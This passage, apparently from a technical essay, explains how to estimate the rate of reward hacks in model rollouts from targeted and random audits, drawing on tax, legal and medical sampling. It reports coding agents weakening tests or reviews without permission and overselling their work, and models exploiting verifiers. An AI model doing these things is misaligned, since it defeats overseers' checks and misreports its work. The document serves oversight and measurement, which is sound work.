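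The gain was small because even the ideal audit could reduce the variance by only about 7%. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no result is 0.50 at a success rate of 50% and 0.46 at 30% or 70%, so groups with moderate success rates need similar audit probabilities. At 20,000 attempts, having to learn σ cancelled nearly all of the possible gain.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, found a similar limit when dividing human reviews between two types of item according to how well a model's ratings predicted human ratings. Unequal sampling rates saved up to 12.9% of the reviews when the model predicted one type well and the other badly, but barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

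Neyman allocation helps more with hacks, because the standard deviations in the example's strata differ by a factor of five. Proportional allocation has a variance 57% above Neyman's. But a pilot is less informative when hacks are rare, since 150 random reviews would include only seven or eight flagged rollouts and, on average, less than one hack. The team would do better to base this week's division on earlier audits and keep a floor in case the hack shares have changed. The exact division matters little, because any number of flagged reviews from 60 to 240 gives a standard error of about 0.24 points or less.

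### The elusion test

Lawyers have a standard way to check a pile that nobody has flagged. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents that are relevant to the other's requests, and software often decides which documents no lawyer needs to read. An *elusion test* is a review of a random sample from the discarded documents. The proportion of relevant ones in the sample estimates the proportion in the whole pile, as ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* explains. (ACEDS is an association of specialists in electronic evidence.)

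In the example, the discard pile is the 95,000 unflagged rollouts, and the true elusion rate is 0.21%. Even this low rate amounts to 200 missed hacks, or 40% of the total. An elusion rate therefore means little without an estimate of how many hacks the signal caught. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* criticises lawyers who sample only the discard pile, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant.

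A 2018 order by the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* prescribes a check of this kind. If software has excluded documents from review, the party draws random samples of 500 documents it found relevant, 500 that a person rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded. A lawyer who knows the case then reviews all 3,000, mixed together, without knowing which group each came from. Scaling each sample's results up to the size of its group gives an estimate of the search's recall.

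The team in the example could copy the blind review without using more of its budget. Reviewers who know that a rollout is unflagged may read it less carefully, which would make the signal look better than it is.

Recall would still be hard to measure. Suppose reviewers find eight hacks in 129 flagged reviews and one in 471 unflagged reviews. Scaling up gives about 310 flagged hacks and 202 unflagged ones, so the estimated recall is 61%, close to the true 60%. But the unflagged sample has a 37% chance of containing no hacks, in which case the estimate would be 100%. If it contained two, the estimate would be 43%.

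Under the court's order, a recall estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review, but the parties must also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new. For a verifier, one unflagged hack that uses an unknown exploit would matter more than several that repeat a known one.

In a dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, a 2023 order described on FindLaw required Deal Genius to disclose the size of the discard pile, the size of the sample and the number of relevant documents in it. An audit report should likewise give the number of unflagged rollouts, the number reviewed and the number of hacks found. If it says only that the sample was clean, readers can't work out how many hacks might remain. For example, if reviewers find no hacks in a sample of 240 from 95,000 unflagged rollouts, the 95% upper limit is still nearly 1,200 hacks.

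### How tax authorities combine the two

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has divided its audits between these two aims for decades. Its operational audits concentrate on tax returns that look likely to understate the tax owed. Its research audits examine a stratified random sample of returns to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the research audits also provide the training data for a model that helps select returns for operational audits. Random reviews could likewise give a verifier team training examples that its warning signal had missed.

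The random sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021, according to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Only 1,500 of the 4,000 came from a draw in which every return had a chance of selection. The other 2,500 were returns that a model flagged as likely to owe much more tax. IRS officials expect the smaller sample to make the tax gap estimate less certain, especially for particular groups. For example, the number of sampled returns claiming a tax credit for low earners has fallen from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500.

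Staff cuts add to the pressure to target audits. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and 2025. The agency's chief executive told lawmakers that technology now targets audits more efficiently, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Targeted audits alone can't show how much tax is unpaid on the returns the technology doesn't select.

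Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could serve both aims. They treated the returns from the research audits of 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each year, a selection method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and then estimated the average underpayment.

| Selection method | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that changed nothing |
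|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predicted, estimate from a separate random sample | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

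Adaptive Bin Sampling, the researchers' own method, sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment, gives the riskier bins a higher chance of selection, and chooses at random within each bin. It can also set a minimum probability for every bin, which works like a random floor. The method recovered about 95% as much tax as always auditing the returns with the highest predictions, and its estimates are unbiased by design. (The biases of 4.3% and below in the table come from methods that are unbiased in theory, so they reflect chance.)

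Keeping a separate random sample recovered about as much tax but gave a less stable estimate, because the estimate did not use the targeted audits. A verifier team should likewise record the audit probability of every rollout it reviews, including flagged ones, so that all 600 reviews can contribute to the estimate.

Even the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling had a standard deviation 1.7 times that of random selection. This is consistent with the result for Neyman allocation, because that method chooses probabilities to make the estimate precise, while Henderson and colleagues chose theirs mainly to recover tax. Their goal is closer to those in the lower rows of the first table.

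Their simulation was also easier than auditing rollouts because it reviewed up to 6% of the returns each year, ten times the fraction that the example's team can review. Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions still produced a varied sample, partly because the predictions were often wrong, and the researchers warn that this may not happen in a larger population. However, one objection to random tax audits doesn't apply to rollouts. More than half of the random audits in the simulation burdened a taxpayer but changed the tax bill by less than $200, whereas a needless review of a rollout takes up only the reviewer's time.

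Better selection can't make up for examiners who miss problems in the cases they review. The IRS estimates that its research audits fail to detect nearly half of the income tax that individuals underreport. It therefore uses a statistical comparison of examiners to raise its estimate of underreported tax from the detected $145 billion a year to $278 billion. That comparison can't reveal a kind of evasion that every examiner misses.

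### What each side assumes about unknown hacks

Mostly targeted reviews make sense if the unflagged hacks use the same exploits as the flagged ones. Random reviews are then largely wasted, since 240 reviews of unflagged cases yield only one hack every two weeks on average. The reason to make most reviews random is that the signal may miss entire kinds of hack, which could be numerous or growing.

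*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured what happens when each assumption holds in a different kind of audit. A client pays a company to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the company did the agreed training. An auditor reruns selected training steps and compares the results with the company's records. Xia and colleagues divided the checks between steps with unusual records (a sudden change in the loss or an unusual change in the model's weights) and a random sample of the remaining steps.

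In runs of 200 steps, the unusual group contained 9 of the 15 steps in which the researchers had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped an update. They chose enough checks for a 90% chance of selecting at least one altered step. In two settings with altered learning rates, the audit took 49% and 67% less time than uniform sampling. When all the skipped updates fell outside the unusual group, it took 38% more time. The researchers could set these budgets only because they knew where the altered steps were. An auditor who doesn't know this can't tell in advance whether targeting will save time.

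The comparison also changes if the team counts exploits instead of hacks. Suppose again that ten exploits account for 50 hacks each, and that the signal flags every hack from six of them and none from the other four. Reviewing 600 flagged rollouts would almost certainly find all six, but never any of the other four. With 360 flagged and 240 unflagged reviews, the team would find 5.8 of the six and 0.5 of the four on average. This is slightly more exploits in total, even though the audit finds 14 fewer hacks, because the last 240 flagged reviews would mostly find exploits that the team already knew.

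The gain of about 0.3 exploits is small, and it would disappear if the signal flagged at least some hacks from every exploit. But the mixed audit also estimates the hack share and would give much better warning of a failing signal. If the unflagged stratum held 2,000 hacks instead of 200, 240 reviews there would have a 99% chance of finding at least one, compared with 72% for 60 reviews and 0% for a fully targeted audit.

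For the team in the example, a sensible starting point is therefore 360 flagged and 240 unflagged reviews. If the team mainly wants to know whether the hack share has changed, the Neyman split of 129 flagged and 471 unflagged would be better. A fully targeted audit makes sense for short periods, such as the days after engineers discover a new exploit and need more examples to repair the verifier.

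## How a targeted audit distorts the overall error rate

If the team splits its 600 reviews evenly between flagged and unflagged rollouts, it will find on average 18 hacks in the flagged group and 0.6 in the unflagged one. Dividing hacks found by rollouts reviewed gives the *naive rate*, here 3.1%, which is about six times the true hack share of 0.5%. The naive rate is too high because a flagged rollout has a 6% chance of review, while an unflagged one has about a 0.3% chance. It would be right on average if every rollout had the same chance.

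### The bias as a covariance

Let π be a rollout's audit probability, and let y be 1 if the rollout is a hack and 0 if it isn't. Adding up π over all accepted rollouts gives the expected number of reviews, and adding up πy gives the expected number of hacks found. The naive rate is therefore about mean(πy) / mean(π). Subtracting the true hack share, mean(y), leaves

bias = [mean(πy) − mean(π) × mean(y)] / mean(π) = Cov(π, y) / mean(π),

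because a covariance is the mean of a product minus the product of the means.

In the example, mean(πy) is 18.63 / 100,000, or 0.000186. The product of the means is 0.006 × 0.005, or 0.00003. Dividing the difference by the mean audit probability, 0.006, gives a bias of 2.6 percentage points, which raises the rate from 0.5% to 3.1%. The correlation between audit probability and being a hack is only 0.18, but the bias is large because the audit probabilities vary so much.

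The same formula applies to surveys that people choose to join, with the probability of taking part in place of the audit probability. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) derives it and compares forecasts of the 2006 Dutch election. Three polls from web panels, most of whose members had volunteered, missed by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 seats per party, even after adjustments for unrepresentative samples. A survey that drew people at random from the population register missed by an average of 0.4. An audit team can correct its estimate by weighting because it sets the audit probabilities itself, whereas pollsters don't know how likely each person was to volunteer.

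More reviews don't reduce the bias. If the team reviewed 3,000 rollouts from each group, every audit probability would be ten times as high, but the naive rate would still average 3.1%. The usual 95% interval would shrink from 1.7–4.5% to 2.7–3.5%, so the team would become more confident in a wrong estimate. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes Meng's version of the effective sample size, which counts bias as well as random error. By that measure, the naive rate is about as accurate as an estimate from seven randomly chosen reviews, whether the team made 600 reviews or 6,000.

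A random audit can also misestimate the overall error rate. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives a version of the formula for the exact error of a single sample's estimate. This version replaces π with 1 for each item in the sample and 0 for every other item. In a random audit, the resulting covariance is usually not zero, but it averages zero over many audits and tends to shrink as the sample grows.

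### When the naive rate is too low

The covariance is negative if reviewers mostly get rollouts that are unlikely to be hacks. Suppose 50,000 of the 100,000 rollouts are short and contain 100 hacks, and the other 50,000 are long and contain 400. Reviewers with a quota to meet might read 540 short rollouts and 60 long ones. They would find 1.6 hacks on average, which gives a naive rate of 0.26%, about half the true share of 0.5%.

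This can happen unintentionally, for example if reviewers choose their own cases from a queue or skip transcripts that take too long to read. Favoring easy tasks can have the same effect, since most models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* hacked more often as the games became harder. A team that targets suspicious rollouts but skips long ones has two opposing biases, and the resulting rate may look reasonable only because they cancel.

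Unequal audit probabilities don't bias the estimated error rate if they are unrelated to hacking. For example, auditing Tuesday's rollouts at twice the usual rate doesn't bias the estimate if hacks were as common on Tuesday as on other days.

### Verification bias

A targeted audit also makes the signal that guided it look more sensitive than it is. With an even split, about 97% of the hacks found are flagged (18 out of 18.6), although the signal flags only 60% of all hacks. The team could easily conclude that its signal misses almost no hacks.

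The error for honest rollouts goes the other way. Reviewers see about 581 of them, and 282 (49%) are flagged, whereas the signal flags only 4.7% of all honest rollouts. A team that treats its reviewed cases as typical will therefore overrate the signal's ability to catch hacks and greatly underrate its ability to avoid flagging honest rollouts.

Medical researchers know this problem as *verification bias*, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed in 1983. Doctors usually order a biopsy or another definitive test only after a cheaper test comes back positive, so most patients with negative results never learn whether the cheaper test was right. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds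 cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had biopsies, so the five missed cancers represent about 50. Three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had biopsies, so the 50 detected cancers represent about 67. After this correction, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The same correction raises its specificity, the share of healthy patients with a normal scan, from 58% to 91%.

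This mistake used to be common in published research. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg found that researchers had made it without recognising it in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The PSA blood test for prostate cancer is a well-known case. In a study of 6,691 men reported by PBS (2003), the test missed an estimated 82% of tumours in men under 60 and 65% in older men. The lead researcher said that doctors had overrated the test because they did not routinely check healthy readings. The study's estimates were uncertain because only 11% of the men had a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers calculate that, for men under 60, one more cancer among those with low readings would have lowered from 86% to 78% the chance that a random cancer patient had a higher reading than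 a random healthy man.

In the running example, both the naive rate and the signal's apparent recall rise as more reviews go to flagged rollouts. The true error rate is 0.5% and the true recall is 60% in every row.

| Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Naive rate | Share of found hacks that carry the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 570 | 0.5% | 60% |
| 129 | 471 | 1.5% | 89% |
| 300 | 300 | 3.1% | 97% |
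| 360 | 240 | 3.7% | 98% |
| 540 | 60 | 5.4% | 99.6% |
| 600 | 0 | 6.0% | 100% |

Apparent recall is even higher if reviewers examine flagged rollouts more carefully than the rest, for example by running the code instead of only reading it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

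### Precision without recall

Targeted reviews correctly measure the signal's hit rate, or *precision*. If the team draws 300 flagged rollouts at random, it finds 18 hacks on average, which gives the correct 6%. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that, for medical tests, the share of positive results that are correct remains unbiased if the decision to verify depends only on the test result. If doctors also consider other information about the patient, that share can be biased. Similarly, reviewers who pick the flagged rollouts that look worst will probably overestimate the hit rate.

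Reviewing flagged rollouts alone can't establish recall, because it provides no information about hacks in the unflagged ones. Even if the team reviewed all 5,000 flagged rollouts and found all 300 hacks among them, recall could be 100% with no unflagged hacks, 60% with 200, or 1.5% with 20,000.

Reviewing a few unflagged items may not be enough to correct the distortion from a targeted audit. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The examinations found no cancers that the test had missed, and the researchers reported a sensitivity of 100% after correcting for verification bias. A single missed case would have reduced that estimate to 70%.

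### What people checked in 8,600 coding sessions

Selena Zhang's study of coding agents at Transluce relies on a model judge, Claude Opus 5. People tested the judge's precision much more than its recall. The judge checked about 8,600 sessions for overselling and *monitor evasion*, which means weakening tests or reviews without the user's permission. In the public SWE-chat dataset, it found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, it found almost none of either.

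These are not naive rates, because the judge read every session and not just a targeted sample. Their accuracy depends on the judge's errors:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

Zhang and colleagues developed the judge's instructions by running the judge on 100 random sessions, checking cases it called severe, and revising the instructions. They also compared its verdicts with their own hand labels on a small set of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it, and the researchers reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed. The main aim was to avoid false positives among the severe cases.

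Most of this effort improves precision. If Opus 5 classified a severe case as harmless, GPT-5.6 Sol never received it, and a person would probably have noticed the mistake only if the session was in the hand-labelled set. At the rates in SWE-chat, the 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each behaviour, far too few to measure recall. Finding 50 severe cases of overselling by random sampling would take about 2,800 sessions.

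The rates for severe cases are therefore best read as rough lower limits. If every severe verdict was correct but the judge detected only half the cases, severe overselling would occur in 3.6% of SWE-chat sessions. The judge may have missed some cases because it was instructed not to call a case severe without strong evidence. Zhang also notes that lies of omission were hard to detect because the judge had to check the entire transcript. The researchers chose not to measure laziness for similar reasons. But even the lower limit depends on the judge's precision, and the study doesn't report what share of severe verdicts people upheld.

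The study's largest figures, which include milder cases, have the least support. The judge found overselling in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions and monitor evasion in 14.7%, but GPT-5.6 Sol challenged only the severe verdicts. It is also unclear how far the rates apply to other users, because one person's sessions produced 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total, possibly because that person had given the agents explicit review rules that they could break.

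### Comparisons over time

A biased rate can't reliably show whether hacking is increasing, because the bias itself can change. It depends on how well the signal finds hacks, which teams try to improve. The next table shows four possible weeks. In each, the signal flags 5,000 rollouts, and the team reviews 300 flagged and 300 unflagged ones.

| Situation | Total hacks | Flagged hacks | True hack share | Naive rate |
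|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signal | 500 | 300 | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Better signal, same number of hacks | 500 | 450 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Better signal, after a repair to the verifier | 400 | 360 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Original signal, new hacks that it rarely flags | 500 | 100 | 0.5% | 1.2% |

In the third row, engineers have repaired part of the verifier and removed a fifth of the hacks, but the naive rate is higher than before. A manager who looked only at that rate might undo a good repair. The last row is more worrying, because the team has changed nothing and the naive rate has dropped by more than half only because the model has moved to hacks that the signal misses. Keeping the targeting rule fixed therefore isn't enough to make the rates comparable from week to week.

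Changing how the reviews are divided also changes the naive rate. Increasing the flagged reviews from 300 to 360 raises it from 3.1% to 3.7%, with the same hacks and signal.

The tax simulation by Henderson and colleagues shows the same effect in real data. About 47% of random audits changed the tax bill by at least $200, compared with 64% of fully targeted ones, although both samples came from the same pool of returns. A tax authority that switched from random to targeted audits could therefore report a sharp rise in underpayment even if taxpayers' behavior hadn't changed.

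Selecting each model's rollouts differently also distorts comparisons between models. In Zhang's data, the judge found overselling in 62% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of those with Claude Opus 4.7. But each figure comes from fewer than 50 sessions, and users gave the models different tasks, so Zhang warns against ranking models by these rates.

### Signals that learn from their own finds

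Many teams will want to retrain their signal on the hacks that reviewers confirm. With an even split of reviews, the old signal had already flagged about 97% of those hacks, so the new one learns mostly from what the old one could detect.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this kind of loop in software that sends police to places where they have found crime before. Their model has one officer, two areas, and an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day, the officer goes to the area that matches a ball drawn at random from the urn, and the ball is then put back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

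If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of visits to the first area is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on luck in the early draws. If the crime rates are 10% in the first area and 11% in the second, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, one of two areas had 56.7% of the estimated crime, but the model converged on sending it 100% of patrols.

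Suppose two exploits are equally common, but 80% of a verifier audit's targeted reviews go to rollouts that resemble the first and 20% to rollouts that resemble the second. If both kinds of review are equally likely to find a hack, 80% of the new examples will show the first exploit. A targeting signal that divides the next reviews in proportion to these examples will keep the same imbalance. If reviews aimed at the first exploit are 10% more likely to succeed, its share of reviews will reach 91% after ten rounds of retraining. This process will never direct reviews to an exploit that nobody has found, because there are no examples of it.

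Real signals are less rigid than the urn. A language model trained on one exploit may recognise another, and repairing an exploit stops new examples of it from appearing. The model in the tax simulation also learned from its own selections but still chose a varied sample. Making some selections at random reduced the bias of its estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%.

Adding hacks found in random audits to those found in targeted ones may not remove the distortion. In Ensign and colleagues' model, residents reported crimes in both areas every day, but patrols still converged on the wrong split between the areas. The researchers corrected this by discarding more of the crimes found in heavily patrolled areas, which serves the same purpose as weighting. The IRS avoids this feedback loop by keeping its targeted audits out of the training data for its main risk model. A verifier team would find this hard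 to copy because 600 random reviews yield only about three hacks to train on.

### If the only aim is to repair the verifier

These biases don't invalidate confirmed hacks, so a team that only wants examples for immediate repairs can ignore the naive rate.

The bias matters when the team decides which exploit to repair first. Suppose the 300 flagged hacks come equally from two exploits and the 200 unflagged ones come from a third. If the team splits its reviews evenly, it finds on average about nine examples of each flagged exploit and 0.6 of the third. The most common exploit therefore looks like the rarest, and in 53% of such audits it doesn't appear at all.

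The distortion also matters when the team decides whether to stop auditing. After engineers repair the two flagged exploits, reviewers will find nothing in the flagged cases, but training will continue to reward the other 200 hacks every week. The team could also conclude from the signal's apparent recall of 97% that reviewing unflagged cases is a waste of time, even though only those reviews could reveal the third exploit.

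## Estimating the overall rate from a targeted audit

To correct the naive rate of 3.1%, the team can weight each review by the number of rollouts it represents. With 300 reviews in each group, a flagged review represents about 16.7 rollouts (5,000/300) and an unflagged review represents about 317 (95,000/300).

### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each reviewed item as one over its chance of selection. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) gave the general form, now called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. If rollout i has audit probability πᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of hacks is the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the reviewed rollouts. Dividing by the number of accepted rollouts gives the estimated hack share.

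To show that the estimator is unbiased, *Unequal probability sampling*, a textbook chapter, rewrites the sum so that it covers every rollout, reviewed or not. Let δᵢ be 1 if the audit selects rollout i and 0 if it doesn't. The average of δᵢ over many audits is πᵢ, so

E[Σ δᵢyᵢ/πᵢ] = Σ E[δᵢ]yᵢ/πᵢ

= Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = Σ yᵢ,

which is the true number of hacks.

In the example, reviewers find on average 18 flagged hacks, which count for 18 × 16.7 = 300, and 0.63 unflagged hacks, which count for 0.63 × 317 = 200. The total is 500, or 0.5% of the accepted rollouts.

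The proof holds for any warning signal, but every audit probability must be known and above zero. A useless signal makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The audit system should store each probability when it makes the draw, because the team may not be able to reconstruct it after retraining the signal.

The probabilities can depend on results that arrive during the audit. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that has a language model score its customer-service records and pays people to check some of them. The company can decide whether to check a record after seeing its score. Weighting keeps the estimate unbiased as long as every record has some chance of being checked.

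### When the audit finds no unflagged hack

An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in any one audit. With 300 unflagged reviews, the team finds no unflagged hack 53% of the time. If it also finds the expected 18 flagged hacks, it reports an overall hack share of 0.3%, which treats all 95,000 unflagged rollouts as correct. But by the rule of three, finding no hacks in 300 reviews is consistent with a hack share of up to about 1% among the unflagged rollouts, or roughly 950 hacks.

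Debabrata Basu mocked this kind of behaviour in *The Circus Example*, a story from 1971. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. The owner plans to weigh Sambo, who is of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw that gives Sambo a 99% chance and each of the others a chance of 1 in 4,900. If the draw selects Sambo, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If it selects big Jumbo, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. Both estimates are far from the true total, even though the estimator is unbiased.

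A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of items. In Basu's story, this gives an estimate of 50 times the selected elephant's weight. It doesn't help the team, because the weights of its 600 reviews already add up to exactly 100,000, the known number of items. The team's problem is that more than half of its audits contain no unflagged hack to weight.

### Intervals for a handful of hits

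The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. To calculate the standard error, the team puts the hack share it observed in each stratum into the variance formula for stratified samples. If the team found no unflagged hacks, the observed share in the unflagged stratum is zero, so that stratum adds nothing to the standard error even though it is the largest source of uncertainty. In the example, the interval then runs from 0.17% to 0.43% and excludes the true 0.5%. Overall, about 43% of the "95%" intervals calculated this way in the example would miss the true share.

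Resampling the hacks that reviewers found doesn't solve the problem. The *Poisson bootstrap* imitates repeated audits by counting each discovered hack a random number of times, once on average. It can't add a kind of hack that the real audit missed, so its upper limit here is still only 0.45%.

The robotaxi company Waymo faces a similar problem in estimating how often its cars do something rare, such as making a traffic jam worse. It simulates large numbers of drives, and a model helps choose which events people review. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes an *exponential bootstrap*, which multiplies the weight of each discovered event by a random number from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, adds up the results, and repeats this thousands of times. The lower limit is the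 value that 2.5% of the totals fall below. For the upper limit, the method adds one imaginary event that the audit just missed, with its own random multiplier, and takes the value that 97.5% of the totals fall below.

The weight of the imaginary event matters a lot. In the example, a hack that the audit narrowly missed could be unflagged, so its weight should be 317. The table compares the two kinds of interval when reviewers find 18 flagged hacks.

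| Unflagged hacks found | Chance | Estimated hack share | Usual 95% interval | Exponential bootstrap, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 0.30% | 0.17% to 0.43% | 0.18% to 1.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 0.62% | 0% to 1.3% | 0.25% to 2.1% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.93% | 0.05% to 1.8% | 0.35% to 2.6% |

The bootstrap intervals are conservative here, since about 99% of them would contain the true share. If an audit finds no hacks, the estimate is based only on the imaginary hack, and the one-sided 95% limit is three times that hack's weight. For 600 random reviews, the limit is 3 × 167 ≈ 500 hacks, or 0.5%, the same as the rule of three gives.

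In Waymo's simulations, 90% intervals from the Poisson bootstrap almost always missed the true rate when the review budget was very small, while the exponential bootstrap usually stayed close to its stated error rate. One heavily weighted event can greatly change both the estimate and its interval. In Waymo's real data, reviewers confirmed 38 events of one type, all with small weights, which gave a rate of 231 on an anonymised scale and a 90% interval from 149 to 472. Adding a second type, for which they had found only one event, with a large weight, raised the estimate to 385 and the upper limit to 2,060.

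Another advantage of the exponential bootstrap is that its limits always rise when the audit finds another type of hack, which is useful to a team that reports hacks by exploit. With some older methods, the lower limit can fall, although the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. For example, suppose an audit finds 100 hacks of one type, each with weight 1, and a standard method gives a lower 90% limit of 84. If the audit then finds one hack of a second type with weight 100, the lower limit for both types together falls to 68.

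If auditors have many different weights, giving the imaginary event the largest possible one can make the upper limit too high to be useful, so Chen, Zhou and colleagues estimate a smaller weight. Their default assumes audit probabilities proportional to the square root of the hack rate, as in Neyman allocation when hacks are rare. When the simulated audit probabilities were nearly proportional to the hack rate itself, some of the 90% intervals based on this default missed the true rate more than 35% of the time. The even split in the example targets audits almost as aggressively, so the team should use the full weight of 317.

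A simpler method is to calculate an exact upper limit for each stratum and add them. If each of the two limits has a 2.5% chance of being too low, the chance that their total is too low is at most 5%. With 18 flagged hacks and no unflagged ones, this gives an upper limit of 1.6%, compared with 1.3% for a one-sided exponential bootstrap. The higher limit may be worth accepting because its guarantee doesn't depend on simulations.

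Survey software may offer another method, which Edward Korn and Barry Graubard proposed in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998). It puts an effective sample size into the exact formula for random samples. However, the effective sample size is calculated from the estimated variance, which is far too small if reviewers found no unflagged hacks. In the example, the effective sample size would be about 6,400, more than ten times the number of reviews. A team that uses this method should at least cap it at 600, the actual number of reviews.

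All these intervals assume that the team calculates them once, at the end of the audit, and repeated checks require wider ones.

### Letting a model predict every label

Horvitz-Thompson uses the warning signal only to choose rollouts. *Augmented inverse-probability weighting* also uses a model's prediction for every rollout, including those that nobody reviews. If m(vᵢ) is the predicted probability that rollout i is a hack, based on characteristics vᵢ that the team knows for all N rollouts, then

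estimated hack share = (1/N) Σ m(vᵢ) + (1/N) Σ δᵢ[yᵢ − m(vᵢ)]/πᵢ.

The first sum is the share the model predicts. The second uses the audit to estimate the model's total error. If the model predicts 800 hacks and the weighted reviews suggest that this total is 300 too high, the estimate is 500.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the model is bad. On average δᵢ/πᵢ is 1, so the predictions cancel, leaving only yᵢ. But the prediction for a rollout must not use that rollout's own label. The usual solution is to divide the rollouts into groups and predict each group with a model trained on reviews from the others. Kim calls the estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right, and in an audit the team knows the selection probabilities.

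*Prediction-powered inference*, introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to labels from a random sample. It adds the predictions' average error on labelled cases to the average prediction. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn against *double-dipping*, or training the model on the same labels that later correct it, because the model's errors then look too small. When they did this with house-price data, the confidence intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

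The standard version also requires the labelled cases to be typical of the rest. If the team treats every flag as a prediction of 1 and leaves out the weights, the even split of reviews gives an average estimate of −42%. This happens because half the reviewed rollouts are flagged and nearly all of those are honest, which makes the correction for false alarms about ten times too large. With the weights, the average estimate is 0.5% again.

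Even when the method is unbiased, poor predictions can make it less precise than using no predictions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the method's variance. With 600 random reviews in the example, the standard error is 0.29 percentage points without predictions but 0.89 points if every flag counts as a predicted hack. It is larger with the flags because they mark 4,700 honest rollouts, and all those errors have to be estimated from a small sample.

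A tuned version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the predictions get. The best weight here counts each flag as about 0.058 of a hack, which is the hack rate among flagged rollouts (6%) minus the rate among the rest (0.2%). The standard error is then 0.28 percentage points, barely lower than without predictions.

The gain is small because the flag is a weak predictor of any one rollout's true label. In the example, the squared correlation between the predictions and the true labels, R², is only 0.03. Kim shows that with unlimited predictions, the number of random reviews needed for a given precision falls from n to n(1 − R²). If R² is 0.1, an evaluation that would otherwise need 100 reviews needs 95 with 200 model ratings and 92 with 400. If R² is 0.8, it needs 33 with 200 ratings and 25 with 400.

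| Signal | Recall | False-positive rate | R² | Reviews as precise as 600 without predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example's flag | 60% | 4.7% | 0.03 | 581 |
| A monitor like the best on MALT | 98% | 5% | 0.08 | 550 |
| The same recall, fewer false alarms | 98% | 0.5% | 0.48 | 310 |
| The same recall, very few false alarms | 98% | 0.1% | 0.81 | 112 |

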